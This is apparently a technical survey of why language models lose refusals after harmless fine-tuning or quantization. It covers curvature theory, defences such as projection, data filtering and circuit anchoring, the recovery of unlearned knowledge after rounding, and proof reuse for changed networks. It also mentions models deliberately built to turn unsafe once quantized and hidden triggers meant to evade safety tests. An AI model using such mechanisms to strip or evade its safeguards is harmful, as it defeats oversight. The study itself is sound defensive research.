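The loss of refusals after harmless fine-tuning is puzzling if safety behaviour depends on only a few of the billions of directions in which the weights can move. A direction here is a fixed pattern of changes to all the weights. If safety behaviour depends on d directions in a model with n weights, a random step has about d/n of its squared length in those directions. For 1,000 directions and 8 billion weights, that is one part in 8 million, so a random step should leave refusals almost unchanged.

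Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, prove a version of this result and explain why it may not hold for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning steps follow the slope of the task's loss rather than random directions. That slope changes as the weights move, so later steps may move along the sensitive directions even if the first step avoids them.

### The fourth-power law

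Springer and colleagues define safety loss as the drop in the average log-probability that a model gives to ideal answers. They measure sensitivity with Fisher information, a matrix F built from the gradients of the log-probabilities of the model's answers. For a small weight change Δ, the safety loss is approximately

½ ΔᵀFΔ.

The sensitive directions are the eigenvectors of F with the largest eigenvalues. Moving a distance δ along a direction with eigenvalue λ has an effect of about ½λδ², so moving twice as far has four times the effect.

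Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and H the matrix of that loss's second derivatives. After a short training time t, the weights have moved by approximately

−t·g + (t²/2)·H·g.

If g is almost perpendicular to the sensitive directions, the first term does little harm. But H·g, which describes how the slope changes direction during training, can still have a component along them. Springer and colleagues call this curvature coupling. Movement along the sensitive directions then grows as t². The safety loss is proportional to the square of that movement, so it grows as t⁴, and doubling the training time multiplies the lower bound on the loss by 16.

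The effect appears in a model with two weights, u and s, that both start at 0. The fine-tuning loss is −u + c·u·s, and the safety loss is ½λs². At first, the fine-tuning loss has a slope only in u. As u grows, the slope in s becomes c·u, which pushes s to about −c·t²/2 after training time t. The safety loss is then about λc²t⁴/8. With c = 1 and λ = 8, it is about 0.0001 at t = 0.1 and 0.0016 at t = 0.2. Springer and colleagues use this kind of curve, which looks flat and then rises steeply, to explain why refusals can seem to collapse suddenly.

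The derivation assumes that the original model gives exactly the ideal answers to safety prompts, though an appendix replaces this with a weaker local condition. It also assumes that the weights stay close enough to their starting point for the approximations to hold, that the coupling is nonzero, and that training follows the gradient continuously instead of in finite steps.

Even with these assumptions, the proof doesn't show that the loss grows at least as fast as t⁴. The error in ½ΔᵀFΔ can be proportional to the cube of the distance moved, and that distance is proportional to t. The proof therefore subtracts an error of order t³, which exceeds t⁴ when t is small.

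The gap matters because the fourth-power law can fail. Suppose the safety loss in the example were ½λ(s + c·u²/2)² instead. F and the coupling would be the same at the start, but the points with no safety loss would now form the floor of a curved valley. The training path would run along that floor, so the loss would grow much more slowly than t⁴. Springer and colleagues consider rotating sensitive directions in an appendix, where they require the coupling to outweigh the rotation. It is safest to read the law as a result about safety losses that are almost exactly quadratic, which doesn't show that harm is, in the paper's words, "structurally inevitable".

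### What the experiments confirm

Springer and colleagues tested two parts of the theory on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. They estimated F from 100 safe answers and found that a few of its eigenvalues were much larger than the rest. Some of this concentration is automatic, because a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues.

They then calculated an overlap score, essentially ΔᵀFΔ, where Δ is the weight change from fine-tuning. With full fine-tuning, the score was higher for harmful data and for bad medical or financial advice than for ordinary tasks. But it did not distinguish 100 instruction examples that other researchers had chosen because they tend to damage safety, and with LoRA it had no clear relation to harm.

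No experiment checked whether the loss grows as t⁴ or measured the coupling, which would have taken too much computation. The overlap results would look the same if the first gradient already pointed into the sensitive directions. The loss would then grow as t², and curvature would not be needed to explain it.

The results also show that fine-tuning does not always increase harmfulness. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, Llama-3.2-3B scored 1.11 before fine-tuning and 1.10 after LoRA training on either 100 maths problems or dialogue summaries. Training on the same maths problems raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 1.24 to 3.63.

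### Recognizing harm without refusing

Guo and colleagues argue instead that a fine-tuned model still recognizes harmful requests, but its last layers no longer turn that recognition into a refusal. They call this a failure of routing.

To test this, they converted each layer's intermediate values into token scores and compared the scores of refusal words with those of compliance words. After training on 100 harmless examples, the refusal scores still rose through the layers, but the compliance scores rose earlier and ended higher. Starting each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut one model's attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1% without changing any weights. For a version of the model with less safety training, the rate fell only from 85.7% to 34.9%.

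Guo and colleagues also copied values from the original model into the fine-tuned one. Copying the final layer's output at the start of the answer restored 96.9% of the gap between refusal and compliance scores. This is limited evidence about where the damage occurred, because after the final layer the model only normalizes the values and converts them into token scores. Copying that layer's output would therefore restore most of the gap wherever the damage was. Copying the output of earlier layers restored less, which is more informative, although the copied values covered only one position in the text.

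Their Fisher measurements also point to the last layers. The largest eigenvalue for safety rose 11.2-fold in part of the last layer, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. However, they calculated these values from fixed refusal answers. When a model gives such an answer a probability near 1, the gradient for that answer is near zero, so the eigenvalues shrink as the model learns to refuse and grow when it stops refusing. The rise could therefore be a symptom of lost refusals, but that wouldn't explain why the middle layers continued to flatten while the last ones sharpened.

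Guo and colleagues found that safety training made the largest eigenvalues about 100 times smaller in most layers, which complicates Springer and colleagues' picture of safety as a region of sharp curvature. A flatter starting point doesn't contradict the fourth-power law, but it weakens the lower bound.

Other evidence places refusal earlier in the network. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied weights from safety-trained models into matching models that did not refuse. They searched six times for the most useful group of feed-forward weights (those that process each token separately), and layers 8 to 11 ranked first each time. In a 32-layer Llama model, copying the second half of the network produced at most 2 refusals in 30 on any of three tests. These results can be consistent with the evidence for later layers, because the layers that create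 refusal when copied need not be the ones where fine-tuning disrupts it. Protecting only the last layers is still risky.

### Are safety directions separate from useful ones?

Many defences assume that a developer can identify safety directions and keep training away from them. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and took the main directions of the difference. They then fine-tuned the models on maths problems or harmful answers and kept only the part of each update that lay in those directions.

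Keeping only the part of each update along the main directions made the maths update more useful and the harmful update more harmful than keeping an equal share along random directions. In another experiment, the training data was 80% maths and 20% harmful answers. Removing the main directions from the update reduced harmfulness about as much as removing random ones, but hurt maths performance more. Any training seems to have a large effect along these directions.

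This also weakens the case for curvature as the main cause. If useful learning and safety share directions, many harmless tasks will move the weights along the sensitive directions from the first step. The d/n calculation then fails simply because task gradients aren't random.

The experiments tested only linear subspaces, so safety might still be separable another way. They do show that a defence should be judged at equal task performance, because blocking part of an update can make a model safer merely by preventing it from learning. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) makes this argument about SafeLoRA, which projects a finished LoRA update onto directions taken from the difference between the base and aligned weights.

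### Smaller and flatter updates

The simplest constraint is a training method that disturbs the model less. Guo and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with LoRA and with ASAM, which searches for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. The table gives results for a Llama-3.1-8B model fine-tuned on harmless instructions. Before fine-tuning, the model had an attack success rate of 0% and scored 63.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

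| Method | Attack success, 100 examples | Attack success, 5,000 examples | MMLU, 100 examples | MMLU, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 59.6% | 67.6% | 47.2% | 27.6% |
| ASAM | 42.1% | 49.4% | 53.2% | 35.8% |
| LoRA | 11.0% | 31.2% | 65.3% | 63.2% |

LoRA helped most, but it gave less protection as the amount of training data increased. The MMLU scores show that the damage from full fine-tuning extended well beyond refusals. Random guessing gives 25%, so the model trained on 5,000 examples had lost most of what the test measures. Gentler training settings might have preserved more of the model's refusals and MMLU performance.

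### Projecting updates

A projection method removes the part of each update that would affect safety. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, collect the inputs X that a layer receives when the original model refuses harmful prompts. They then restrict the change in the layer's weights, ΔW, so that

ΔW·X ≈ 0.

The layer's output for those inputs, (W + ΔW)X, therefore stays almost the same. Because the layer multiplies its input by W, this holds for large updates as well as small ones. But it holds only for the collected inputs and others composed of the same directions, and only if earlier layers keep producing the same inputs.

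Peng and colleagues therefore add a penalty on changes to internal features linked to refusal. They argue that limiting only the weights or only the internal values is not enough. Their argument uses a first-order formula that omits the combined effect of changing both. But for a fixed prompt, a layer's input changes only if earlier weights have changed, so the argument applies only to methods that leave some weights unprotected or let small changes build up across layers.

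Springer and colleagues argue that curvature defeats projections that use fixed directions. Their theorem doesn't prove this for a method that projects every step. In the two-weight example, removing the s part of every update keeps s at exactly 0, however the fine-tuning loss curves. (An optimizer such as Adam, which rescales each weight's step separately, can undo this if it acts after the projection.)

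The danger comes from the curvature of the safety loss instead. In the curved-valley version of the example, holding s at 0 forces the model up the side of the valley as u grows, and the safety loss becomes λc²t⁴/8, the same growth that the projection was meant to prevent. So the objection to fixed directions is reasonable, but it depends on the sensitive directions rotating, which the main theorem leaves out.

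Fixed projections can still work well in tests. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) reports that three models fine-tuned on maths problems using its method, GuardSpace, had an average harmfulness score of 3.2%. The score also stayed low when up to 20% of the training data was harmful.

*SPARD* (2026) recomputes the safety gradient at each step instead of relying on fixed directions. After an ordinary training step, it uses the gradient at the new weights to estimate whether the loss on a set of safety examples exceeds a limit, and if so, it moves the weights back along that gradient. The correction is accurate only to first order, so a single step can still exceed the limit. But the next step uses the safety loss at the current weights, so the method can detect drift that a fixed projection would miss.

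*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proves that a limit on average safety loss can also hide failures. If the loss falls by 0.1 on 90 safety prompts and rises by 0.9 on the other 10, the average doesn't change, but the model has become worse on a tenth of the prompts.

### Changing coordinates before freezing weights

Freezing the weights that matter most for safety often fails because safety behaviour depends on many weights together. Suppose a neuron has weights w1 and w2, and harmful prompts always give it the input (1, 1), so its output is w1 + w2. Freezing w1 doesn't protect this output, because training can still change w2. If we instead describe the neuron by the sum and difference of its weights, we can freeze the sum and let training change the difference to learn the new task.

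Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) do this for whole layers in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*. They choose new coordinates based on the inputs each layer receives on safety examples, freeze the coefficients to which the safety loss is most sensitive, and train the rest.

The safety score for a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B averages results on direct harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak, and lower is safer. Ordinary fine-tuning gave a score of 53.8. Freezing 10% of the original weights reduced it to 34.0, and freezing half reduced it to 18.4. Freezing 10% of the coefficients in the new coordinates reduced it to 14.7. The change of coordinates helps, but no theorem limits the remaining harm.

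The frozen coefficients can't drift, whatever the curvature of the fine-tuning loss. However, the method chooses them only once, so it doesn't update the selection if changes to the other coefficients alter which ones are important.

### Filtering the training data

*GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scores each training example by its expected effect on the model, to catch damaging examples that toxicity filters miss. The score is the dot product of two gradients, one for learning the example and one for a simple measure of safety. That measure is how strongly the model prefers to begin its reply to a harmful request with "I", as in "I can't", rather than "Sure". A high score means that learning the example would push the model towards "Sure".

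Their theorem compares this with the true effect of leaving the example out of training. It requires a differentiable safety score, bounded gradients and a small, constant learning rate η. After n steps, the true effect equals

η × (the average dot product during training) + an error of order nη².

The error therefore grows relative to the estimate as training gets longer. The theorem also averages over the weights the model passes through, while the practical method uses only the original weights and one safety prompt. The curvature objection applies here because an example may look harmless at the original weights and become harmful later.

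GradShield fine-tunes the model on all the data and filters the data only if the model fails a safety test. It then retrains from the original weights on the remaining data, adjusts the filtering threshold if necessary, and rejects the fine-tuning job if no attempt passes. In experiments that mixed ordinary and harmful data, the attack success rate stayed below 6%. Hu and colleagues assume that the safety test is reliable and exclude hidden triggers and coded messages designed to evade it.

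Filtering is less promising when ordinary examples in general cause the damage. Guo and colleagues selected the 100 instruction examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful data. Training on them still raised one model's attack success rate from 0% to 54.2%, while training on random examples raised it to 83.0%. With a second selection method, the supposedly safest examples did more damage than random ones to one of three models.

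### Anchoring a safety circuit

*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026) proposes a way to preserve the internal features that produce refusals. The method splits the model's internal values into many simpler features and selects the 1.2% to 1.8% that contribute most to refusals, called the safety circuit. During further training, a penalty keeps these features close to their original values.

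Liu and colleagues' theorem states that if the penalty term is at most ε, the average probability of refusal changes by at most C√ε, so halving this bound requires cutting the penalty term to a quarter. The stated assumptions are that the features are bounded and change smoothly with the weights. They say that the theorem doesn't require the circuit to be the true cause of refusals, but their proof treats the refusal probability as a function of the circuit alone.

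Their own experiment shows this is only partly true. Setting the whole circuit to zero reduced a Llama model's refusal rate from 96.2% to 48.7%, so about half the refusals didn't depend on it. Training could also change how later layers respond to the circuit without changing the circuit itself. Because Liu and colleagues don't calculate C, the theorem gives no numerical guarantee for any of their models.

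The curvature objection is weaker here because the penalty compares the features at the current weights with their original values at every step. It can therefore detect drift in the circuit's features, but not in features outside the circuit.

Liu and colleagues trained models on problems the models had generated themselves, with no safety training. After 500 steps, Qwen3-4B's refusal rate had fallen from 99.0% to 69.9% without the anchor, while all three models trained with the anchor stayed above 95%. After 5,000 steps, Gemma-2-2B refused 95.8% of harmful requests with the anchor and 61.2% without it. Its capability scores were almost equal, at 45.4% with the anchor and 45.8% without it.

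The paper gives the penalty's strength as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another. For a strength of 0.8, it reports only that the model refused fewer than 18% of harmless requests, a rate that could still be far too high for an ordinary assistant.

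## What does quantization do to a language model's safety behaviour?

Quantization changes nearly every weight in a language model, but unlike fine-tuning it doesn't need training data. Anyone can download an open model, round its weights to 4 bits and run it on a laptop in about a quarter of the memory. Small image classifiers can have robustness certificates that rounding would void. Refusals have no such certificates, only test results, so the question is how well the original model's results still describe the rounded copy. At 8 bits they usually describe it well. At 4 bits this depends on the model and on exactly how it is rounded, and at 2 bits refusal rates often fall sharply.

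### Rounding, bit width and calibration

Most methods split the weights into small groups and give each group its own rounding grid. In the simplest version, the grid's step is m / 2^(N−1), where m is the largest weight magnitude in the group and N is the number of bits, so removing one bit doubles the step. If m is 200, the step is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits.

More careful methods run sample text, called calibration data, through the model and choose the rounded values that change its outputs the least. AWQ and GPTQ are the best known. The sample is usually general text, so these methods minimise the error on ordinary writing, not on harmful requests. Other methods also fine-tune the model as they quantize it, which makes the choice of data much more important.

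Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, measured how quantization changed the attack success rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat, which was 0.3% beforehand. After 4-bit quantization with fine-tuning on ordinary conversations, the rate was 18.5% with the AQLM method and 42.3% with QLoRA. With fine-tuning on ten harmful examples instead, the rates were 77.4% and 85.3%. At 8 bits, which allow 16 times as many values as 4 bits, fine-tuning on ordinary conversations still gave rates of 17.1% and 41.7%. This suggests that most of the damage came from the fine-tuning rather than the rounding.

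AWQ quantizes a model without fine-tuning it. Chen and colleagues tested it mainly under an attack that varies how the model samples its words. In the setting with the highest rates, the attack succeeded 25.1% of the time on the original model and 42.4% after AWQ quantized it to 4 bits. The original model's 0.3% rate was measured without this attack, so it is the wrong baseline for these results.

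Their repair trains the quantized model to prefer the original model's answers to its own, and updates only the weights that matter most for safety. Updating the top 60% of the weights reduced the attack success rate on the 4-bit model to 1.8%, compared with 13.9% when only the top 20% were updated.

### How much rounding alone changes refusals

In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) had five linguists rate Llama-3.1-8B's answers to 1,067 difficult questions. The linguists rated 7.4% of the answers unsafe at full precision, 7.8% with a 4-bit method called QUIK and 13.5% with a 2-bit method. A judge model then rated more combinations of model and quantization method. QUIK left Llama's share of safe answers almost unchanged but lowered Mistral-7B's from 84.8% to 76.4%. Another method, AWQ, lowered Llama's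 from 93.1% to 89.5% and Mistral's by less than 2 points, so neither method was safer for both models.

Other results at 4 bits are milder still. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 1.7 to 9 billion weights, and none gave more harmful answers at 4 bits than at full precision. They also measured which words the models' internal values favoured just before the answer began. In three Qwen models, compliant words became more prominent on dangerous prompts. That could be an early sign of weaker refusals, or the models may have worded their refusals differently.

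A language model can also refuse fewer harmful requests when its weights stay the same. As it writes, the model stores intermediate values for the text so far in a KV cache, which engineers often quantize too. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B refused 93.1% of harmful requests normally, 94.4% with a 4-bit cache and 40.6% with a 2-bit cache. DeepSeek-7B's refusal rate already fell from 93.8% to 47.7% at 3 bits.

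### Good general scores can hide lost refusals

Developers often check a quantized model's general quality first and test its safety only if the quality looks poor. Kadadekar (2026) tested this shortcut in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, using 51 combinations of model and quantization format across six models with up to about 7 billion weights. In nine combinations, answer quality fell by less than 2 points or improved, while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ. All nine cases remained after a second judge model relabelled 11,470 answers.

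In the worst case, GPTQ reduced Llama-3.2-1B's refusals by 68 points, while the model's BERTScore, which measures how closely an answer matches a reference text, rose by 8.5 points. Quantization is unlikely to improve a model that much, so the score probably measures similarity of wording more than ability. The study is therefore strong evidence against relying on such scores, but weaker evidence about demanding capability tests.

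Different safety behaviours can also change separately. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, gave Qwen3-4B 300 prompts from each of four benchmarks.

| Qwen3-4B | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit AWQ | Plain 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with requests to deceive | 42.7% | 47.0% | 45.3% | 53.7% |
| Complies with unsafe requests | 14.7% | 13.3% | 11.0% | 19.0% |
| Follows explicit instructions | 83.3% | 80.3% | 77.7% | 82.3% |
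| Handles everyday requests | 66.0% | 62.7% | 62.3% | 57.7% |

Plain 4-bit rounding raised deception by 11 points and barely affected instruction following, while AWQ had a smaller effect, mainly on instruction following. Agnihotri and colleagues give no confidence intervals. With 300 prompts per test, chance can produce differences of 6 to 8 points, so only the rise in deception and the fall on everyday requests under plain 4-bit rounding stand out from chance variation.

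*QuantiBias* (2026) found that refusals held up at low precision while biased answers increased, and it explains such differences by margins. If rounding adds noise of typical size σ to a decision with margin m, the chance that the decision flips is about Φ(−m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Removing a bit doubles σ, so a decision whose margin is 4σ at 5 bits has about a 0.003% chance of flipping at 5 bits, 2.3% at 4 bits and 16% at 3 bits. Alignment training gives refusals of openly harmful requests wide margins, so they survive at lower precision than subtler behaviour does. The formula is also consistent with the sudden collapses at 2 and 3 bits, but it assumes that rounding error acts like random noise, which needs to be tested separately.

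### Is quantization worse than noise of the same size?

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared 4-bit rounding with other weight changes of exactly the same size. The comparison tests whether any weakening of refusals comes from the particular pattern of the rounding error or from the model's general fragility to changes of that size.

The study ran two tests on Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. In the forced start, the model received a harmful request and the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, which it had to continue. In the free start, it received one of 400 jailbreak prompts and wrote the whole reply itself.

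Kaya first checked how much the results vary when nothing important changes. Rounding to 8 bits barely changed the probabilities the models gave to reference text. But in the forced start, only 7% to 35% of the 8-bit replies matched the original's word for word, and the judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts. These changes went both ways and nearly cancelled out, so the overall rate of harmful replies stayed within 1.2 percentage points of the original's. Evidence that quantization harms safety therefore has to come from a shift in the overall rate rather than a changed verdict on one prompt.

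Two shifts stood out at 4 bits. Qwen2.5-3B continued harmful replies more often in the forced start (24.2%, up from 18.0%), and Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreak prompts in the free start (34.8%, down from 45.0%). Llama's refusal rate also rose by 5.7 percentage points on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift in either test.

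For these two cases, Kaya built control models from the rounding error E, the difference between the rounded and original weights. One control subtracts E instead of adding it. Three shuffle the errors within each group of 64 weights, and three replace them with random Gaussian noise scaled to the same size. Two more add half of E or twice E. The table shows the change in harmful or compliant replies, in percentage points.

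| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Error reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Error shuffled, three versions | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian noise, three versions | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The six random controls average +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama, both indistinguishable from zero. 4-bit quantization made Qwen's replies harmful 5.8 points more often than an equal amount of noise did (95% interval 3.0 to 8.7), but it made Llama comply 9.1 points less often than the noise did.

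A linear approximation explains most of the results in the table. When the errors are small, the change in the compliance rate is roughly the sum of each weight's error times the rate's sensitivity to that weight. Flipping the sign of every error therefore flips the sign of the sum, and doubling every error doubles it. Random errors give sums that average to zero, though a single set of random errors can still have a large effect.

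So the result shows that the direction of each shift depends on the exact rounding error, not that rounding errors are unusually harmful in general. The main comparison covers the two cases where the 4-bit model had already shifted, and cases chosen for their large shifts will tend to look extreme beside random controls. Llama's six controls alone range from −7.3 to +6.5. The intervals account for the choice of prompts, but not for having only six random draws.

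The size of the Qwen shift is also uncertain. Kaya, the only human rater, labelled a sample of the forced-start replies and estimated a rise of 19.4 points, compared with the judge model's 6.2. Much of the gap comes from replies that had begun to comply when the length limit cut them off.

The evidence is firmer that neither the number of bits nor a general quality check predicted the shifts in safety behaviour. Applying half the rounding error barely changed Llama's text probabilities but made it 5.8 points less compliant. Of two formats that use 5 bits per weight, counting the stored grid steps, one raised Qwen's harmful replies by 4.1 points, and the other, Q4_K_M from the program llama.cpp, caused no significant change.

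### Why the studies disagree

Studies of the same model and quantization method can reach different results. Kadadekar found that AWQ and GPTQ each cut Llama-3.2-3B's refusals by more than 20 points. Kaya found that AWQ caused no significant change in the same model and that GPTQ reduced its compliance by 5.2 points. Kadadekar used direct harmful requests, while Kaya used jailbreaks. The quantized files also came from different tools, which can produce different weights with the same method. One of Kaya's GPTQ conversions failed so badly that the study excluded it. The studies agree about Q4_K_M, which changed refusals by less than 3 points in all six of Kadadekar's models.

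Other conflicts between studies can come from how they judge answers. Agnihotri and colleagues found that plain 4-bit rounding raised Qwen3-1.7B's compliance with unsafe requests from 56.7% to 77.6%. Prosvirnin and colleagues tested the same model in a different 4-bit format and found that harmful answers fell from 20.4% to 18.8%. In the first study, 42% of the 4-bit answers were repetitive and incoherent. A judge that scores compliance may count such answers as compliant, while one that scores useful harmful detail will not count them as harmful.

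Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, estimated how much such errors matter in eight models with fewer than 2 billion weights. A common keyword test missed refusals typed with a curly apostrophe. With that corrected, the test showed an average drop in refusals of 4.7 points at 4 bits. After calibration against human labels, the drop was 3.6 points and harmful compliance rose by 2.6 points. Results varied widely between models. The corrected keyword test showed a drop of 18.5 points in SmolLM2-1.7B and no significant change in four of the others.

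With the 8-bit method they tested, a model's answer to a prompt also depends on which other prompts the computer processes with it. Reordering 520 prompts changed whether SmolLM2-1.7B refused on 35 of them at 8 bits and on one at 16 bits.

### Forgotten knowledge that returns

Quantization can undo most of the effect of unlearning, which trains a model to forget particular material, such as private data or copyrighted books, without retraining it from scratch. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested unlearning methods that also try to preserve the model's other abilities in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. The models retained an average of 21% of the material they were supposed to forget, which rose to 83% after 4-bit quantization.

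One model that had learned the Harry Potter novels scored 99.8 for reproducing their text. Unlearning reduced the score to 13.0, about the same as that of a model that had never seen the novels. Rounding the unlearned model's weights to 4 bits raised the score to 75.6, which is 89% of what the original model scored at 4 bits. AWQ and GPTQ gave similar results to simple rounding on a set of news articles. Rounding to 8 bits restored little of the unlearned text.

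This happens because unlearning changes the weights very little, to avoid damaging other abilities. If weights are rounded to the nearest multiple of 25, moving each weight by 1 changes the rounded value of only about one in 25. Most weights therefore round to the same values as before unlearning. Refusals usually survive 4-bit rounding much better than unlearning does, perhaps because safety training changes the weights more.

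Zhang and colleagues tried larger updates to selected parts of the model. In the Harry Potter case, this reduced the 4-bit score from 75.6 to 16.4. With another unlearning method, the larger updates also stopped the recovery, but the model's truthfulness score fell from 35.1 to 0.2.

Later unlearning methods have done better at keeping removed knowledge from returning after quantization. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery at 4 or 8 bits, though the model lost some general ability at 4 bits. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit quantization raised an existing method's score for memorised Harry Potter text from 0 to 71.3, while the new method's score stayed at about 0.9. On news articles, the new method's scores rose somewhat. These results cover particular data and formats, so a new format could still bring some of the knowledge back.

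### Testing the copy that people use

Someone can also deliberately prepare a model that looks safe at full precision but behaves unsafely once quantized. Testing the original model would not reveal this and can miss accidental changes too, so developers need to test the quantized model itself.

The most informative test runs the same prompts through the original model and the exact quantized file, using the software and batch settings that users will have. Including an 8-bit copy helps show how many verdicts change for no important reason. The prompts should include both jailbreaks and harmless requests that sound dangerous, because Llama's shift in Kaya's study appeared in both. The test also needs many prompts, since even with 400, the 95% interval for that 10-point shift was about 6 to 14 points. People who use a model through a provider usually can't make this comparison, and may not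 know that the provider has changed the precision.

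## Can an old proof be reused after the weights change?

Verifying a changed network from scratch is safest but slow. A complete verifier may split a hard property into hundreds of cases, and a single changed weight can alter the bounds in all of them. Proofs about software are easier to reuse because an edit usually affects a small part of the program, so engineers can keep the proofs about the rest. Rounding or retraining a network typically changes weights in many layers.

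Cheng and Yan (2020) write in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* that self-driving cars need repeated proofs because developers keep fine-tuning the network that perceives the road.

Several methods reuse work from the old proof to reduce the computation a new one needs. They all require the changed network, and the new proof can still fail, sometimes because the property no longer holds. These methods therefore help maintain a guarantee but don't make it persistent, because a persistent guarantee would have to cover a class of changes in advance.

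### Reusing the case tree

Most complete verifiers use branch and bound, which splits a ReLU into its two cases whenever the bounds are too loose. The splits form a tree whose leaves are the final cases.

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that starts the new proof from the old proof's tree. The tree's leaves together cover every allowed input, whatever the weights are, so proving the property in each leaf proves it overall. IVAN calculates new bounds for the changed network in every leaf and further splits any leaf whose bounds are too loose.

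In the paper's small example, a proof from scratch needs nine bound calculations, one for each node of the tree. Starting at the leaves needs five. IVAN also removes splits that barely improved the bounds last time, which reduces the number to three. When it needs new splits, it favours the ReLUs that helped most in the old proof.

Ugare and colleagues tested networks with 300 to 9,508 neurons. The table shows how many times faster IVAN was than a verifier starting from scratch, so a number below 1 means IVAN was slower. The last three columns give the results for random changes to every weight.

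| Network | 16-bit rounding | 8-bit rounding | 2% change | 5% change | 10% change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 9.5 | 3.1 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| MNIST, fully connected | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, wider | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
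| CIFAR-10, deeper | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

Most of the savings came from hard problems. In the best case, removing unhelpful splits reduced a tree of 345 nodes to one with 14 leaves, and the time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. Easy problems gained little or became slightly slower, but they took little time anyway.

Reusing the old tree helps less as the weights change more. With 10% changes, IVAN was slower than starting from scratch on four of the five networks. The paper lists fine-tuning as a use for the tool, but its experiments cover only rounding and random changes, so they don't show how much time IVAN would save after fine-tuning. If only the last layer changes, a theorem gives a size of change up to which the old tree is certain to be sufficient.

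*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes a later method that also estimates which cases are most likely to contain a counterexample, and uses these estimates to decide which parts of the old tree to visit.

### What cannot be carried over

Reusing a tree is safe because it only determines how to divide up the work, but reusing conclusions from an earlier proof is riskier. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026), the verifier records combinations of active and inactive ReLUs that it has shown to be impossible, so that later proofs can skip them. This made verification up to 1.9 times as fast, but the soundness theorem requires the network to stay the same and each new question to be at least as narrow as the earlier one.

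The two-weight classifier shows why the weights must not change. Suppose a hidden ReLU receives 0.26·x1 − 0.24·x2, where x1 and x2 are both between 0.97 and 1.03. The ReLU's input is always at least 0.005, so a verifier can record that the ReLU is always active. If an engineer then rounds both weights to 0.25, the ReLU's input can fall to −0.015. A verifier that still skipped the inactive case could miss a counterexample in it and certify a false property.

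### Proof templates

Different verification questions about the same image often lead to similar values partway through a network. A template is a box of these values for which a verifier has already proved that the remaining layers give the right answer. If the values for a new question all fall inside the box, the verifier can stop at that layer.

Suppose the two-weight classifier is now the last layer of a larger network, and earlier layers compute x1 and x2. The classifier picks class A whenever both values are between 0.97 and 1.03, so this square region is a template. The worst margin reaches zero on the square from 0.96 to 1.04, so the verifier can enlarge the template almost to that size to cover more questions.

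*Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) uses templates from an original network to verify rounded or pruned versions. Its tool, FANC, has to check that each template is still valid for the new later layers and that the values from the new earlier layers fall inside it. In the example, the template remains valid if the last two weights become 0.27 and 0.23, but FANC discards it as invalid if both become 0.25.

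Before these checks, FANC widens each template to include the values the new network computes for the original image. If no valid template contains the values for a question, FANC continues the ordinary verification to the last layer. It can therefore prove everything the underlying verifier can.

The tests used four image classifiers with 1,400 to 8,960 neurons, all trained for robustness. One test checked whether an attacker could change the classification by altering a 2-by-2 patch of pixels, which takes 729 separate proofs for each MNIST image. On networks rounded to 8 or 16 bits, FANC made verification up to 4.1 times as fast, with a median of 1.55, not counting the time needed to create the templates. On pruned networks, the maximum speedup was 2.8 and the median 1.48. The rounded networks still computed in floating point, so these proofs don't cover integer arithmetic.

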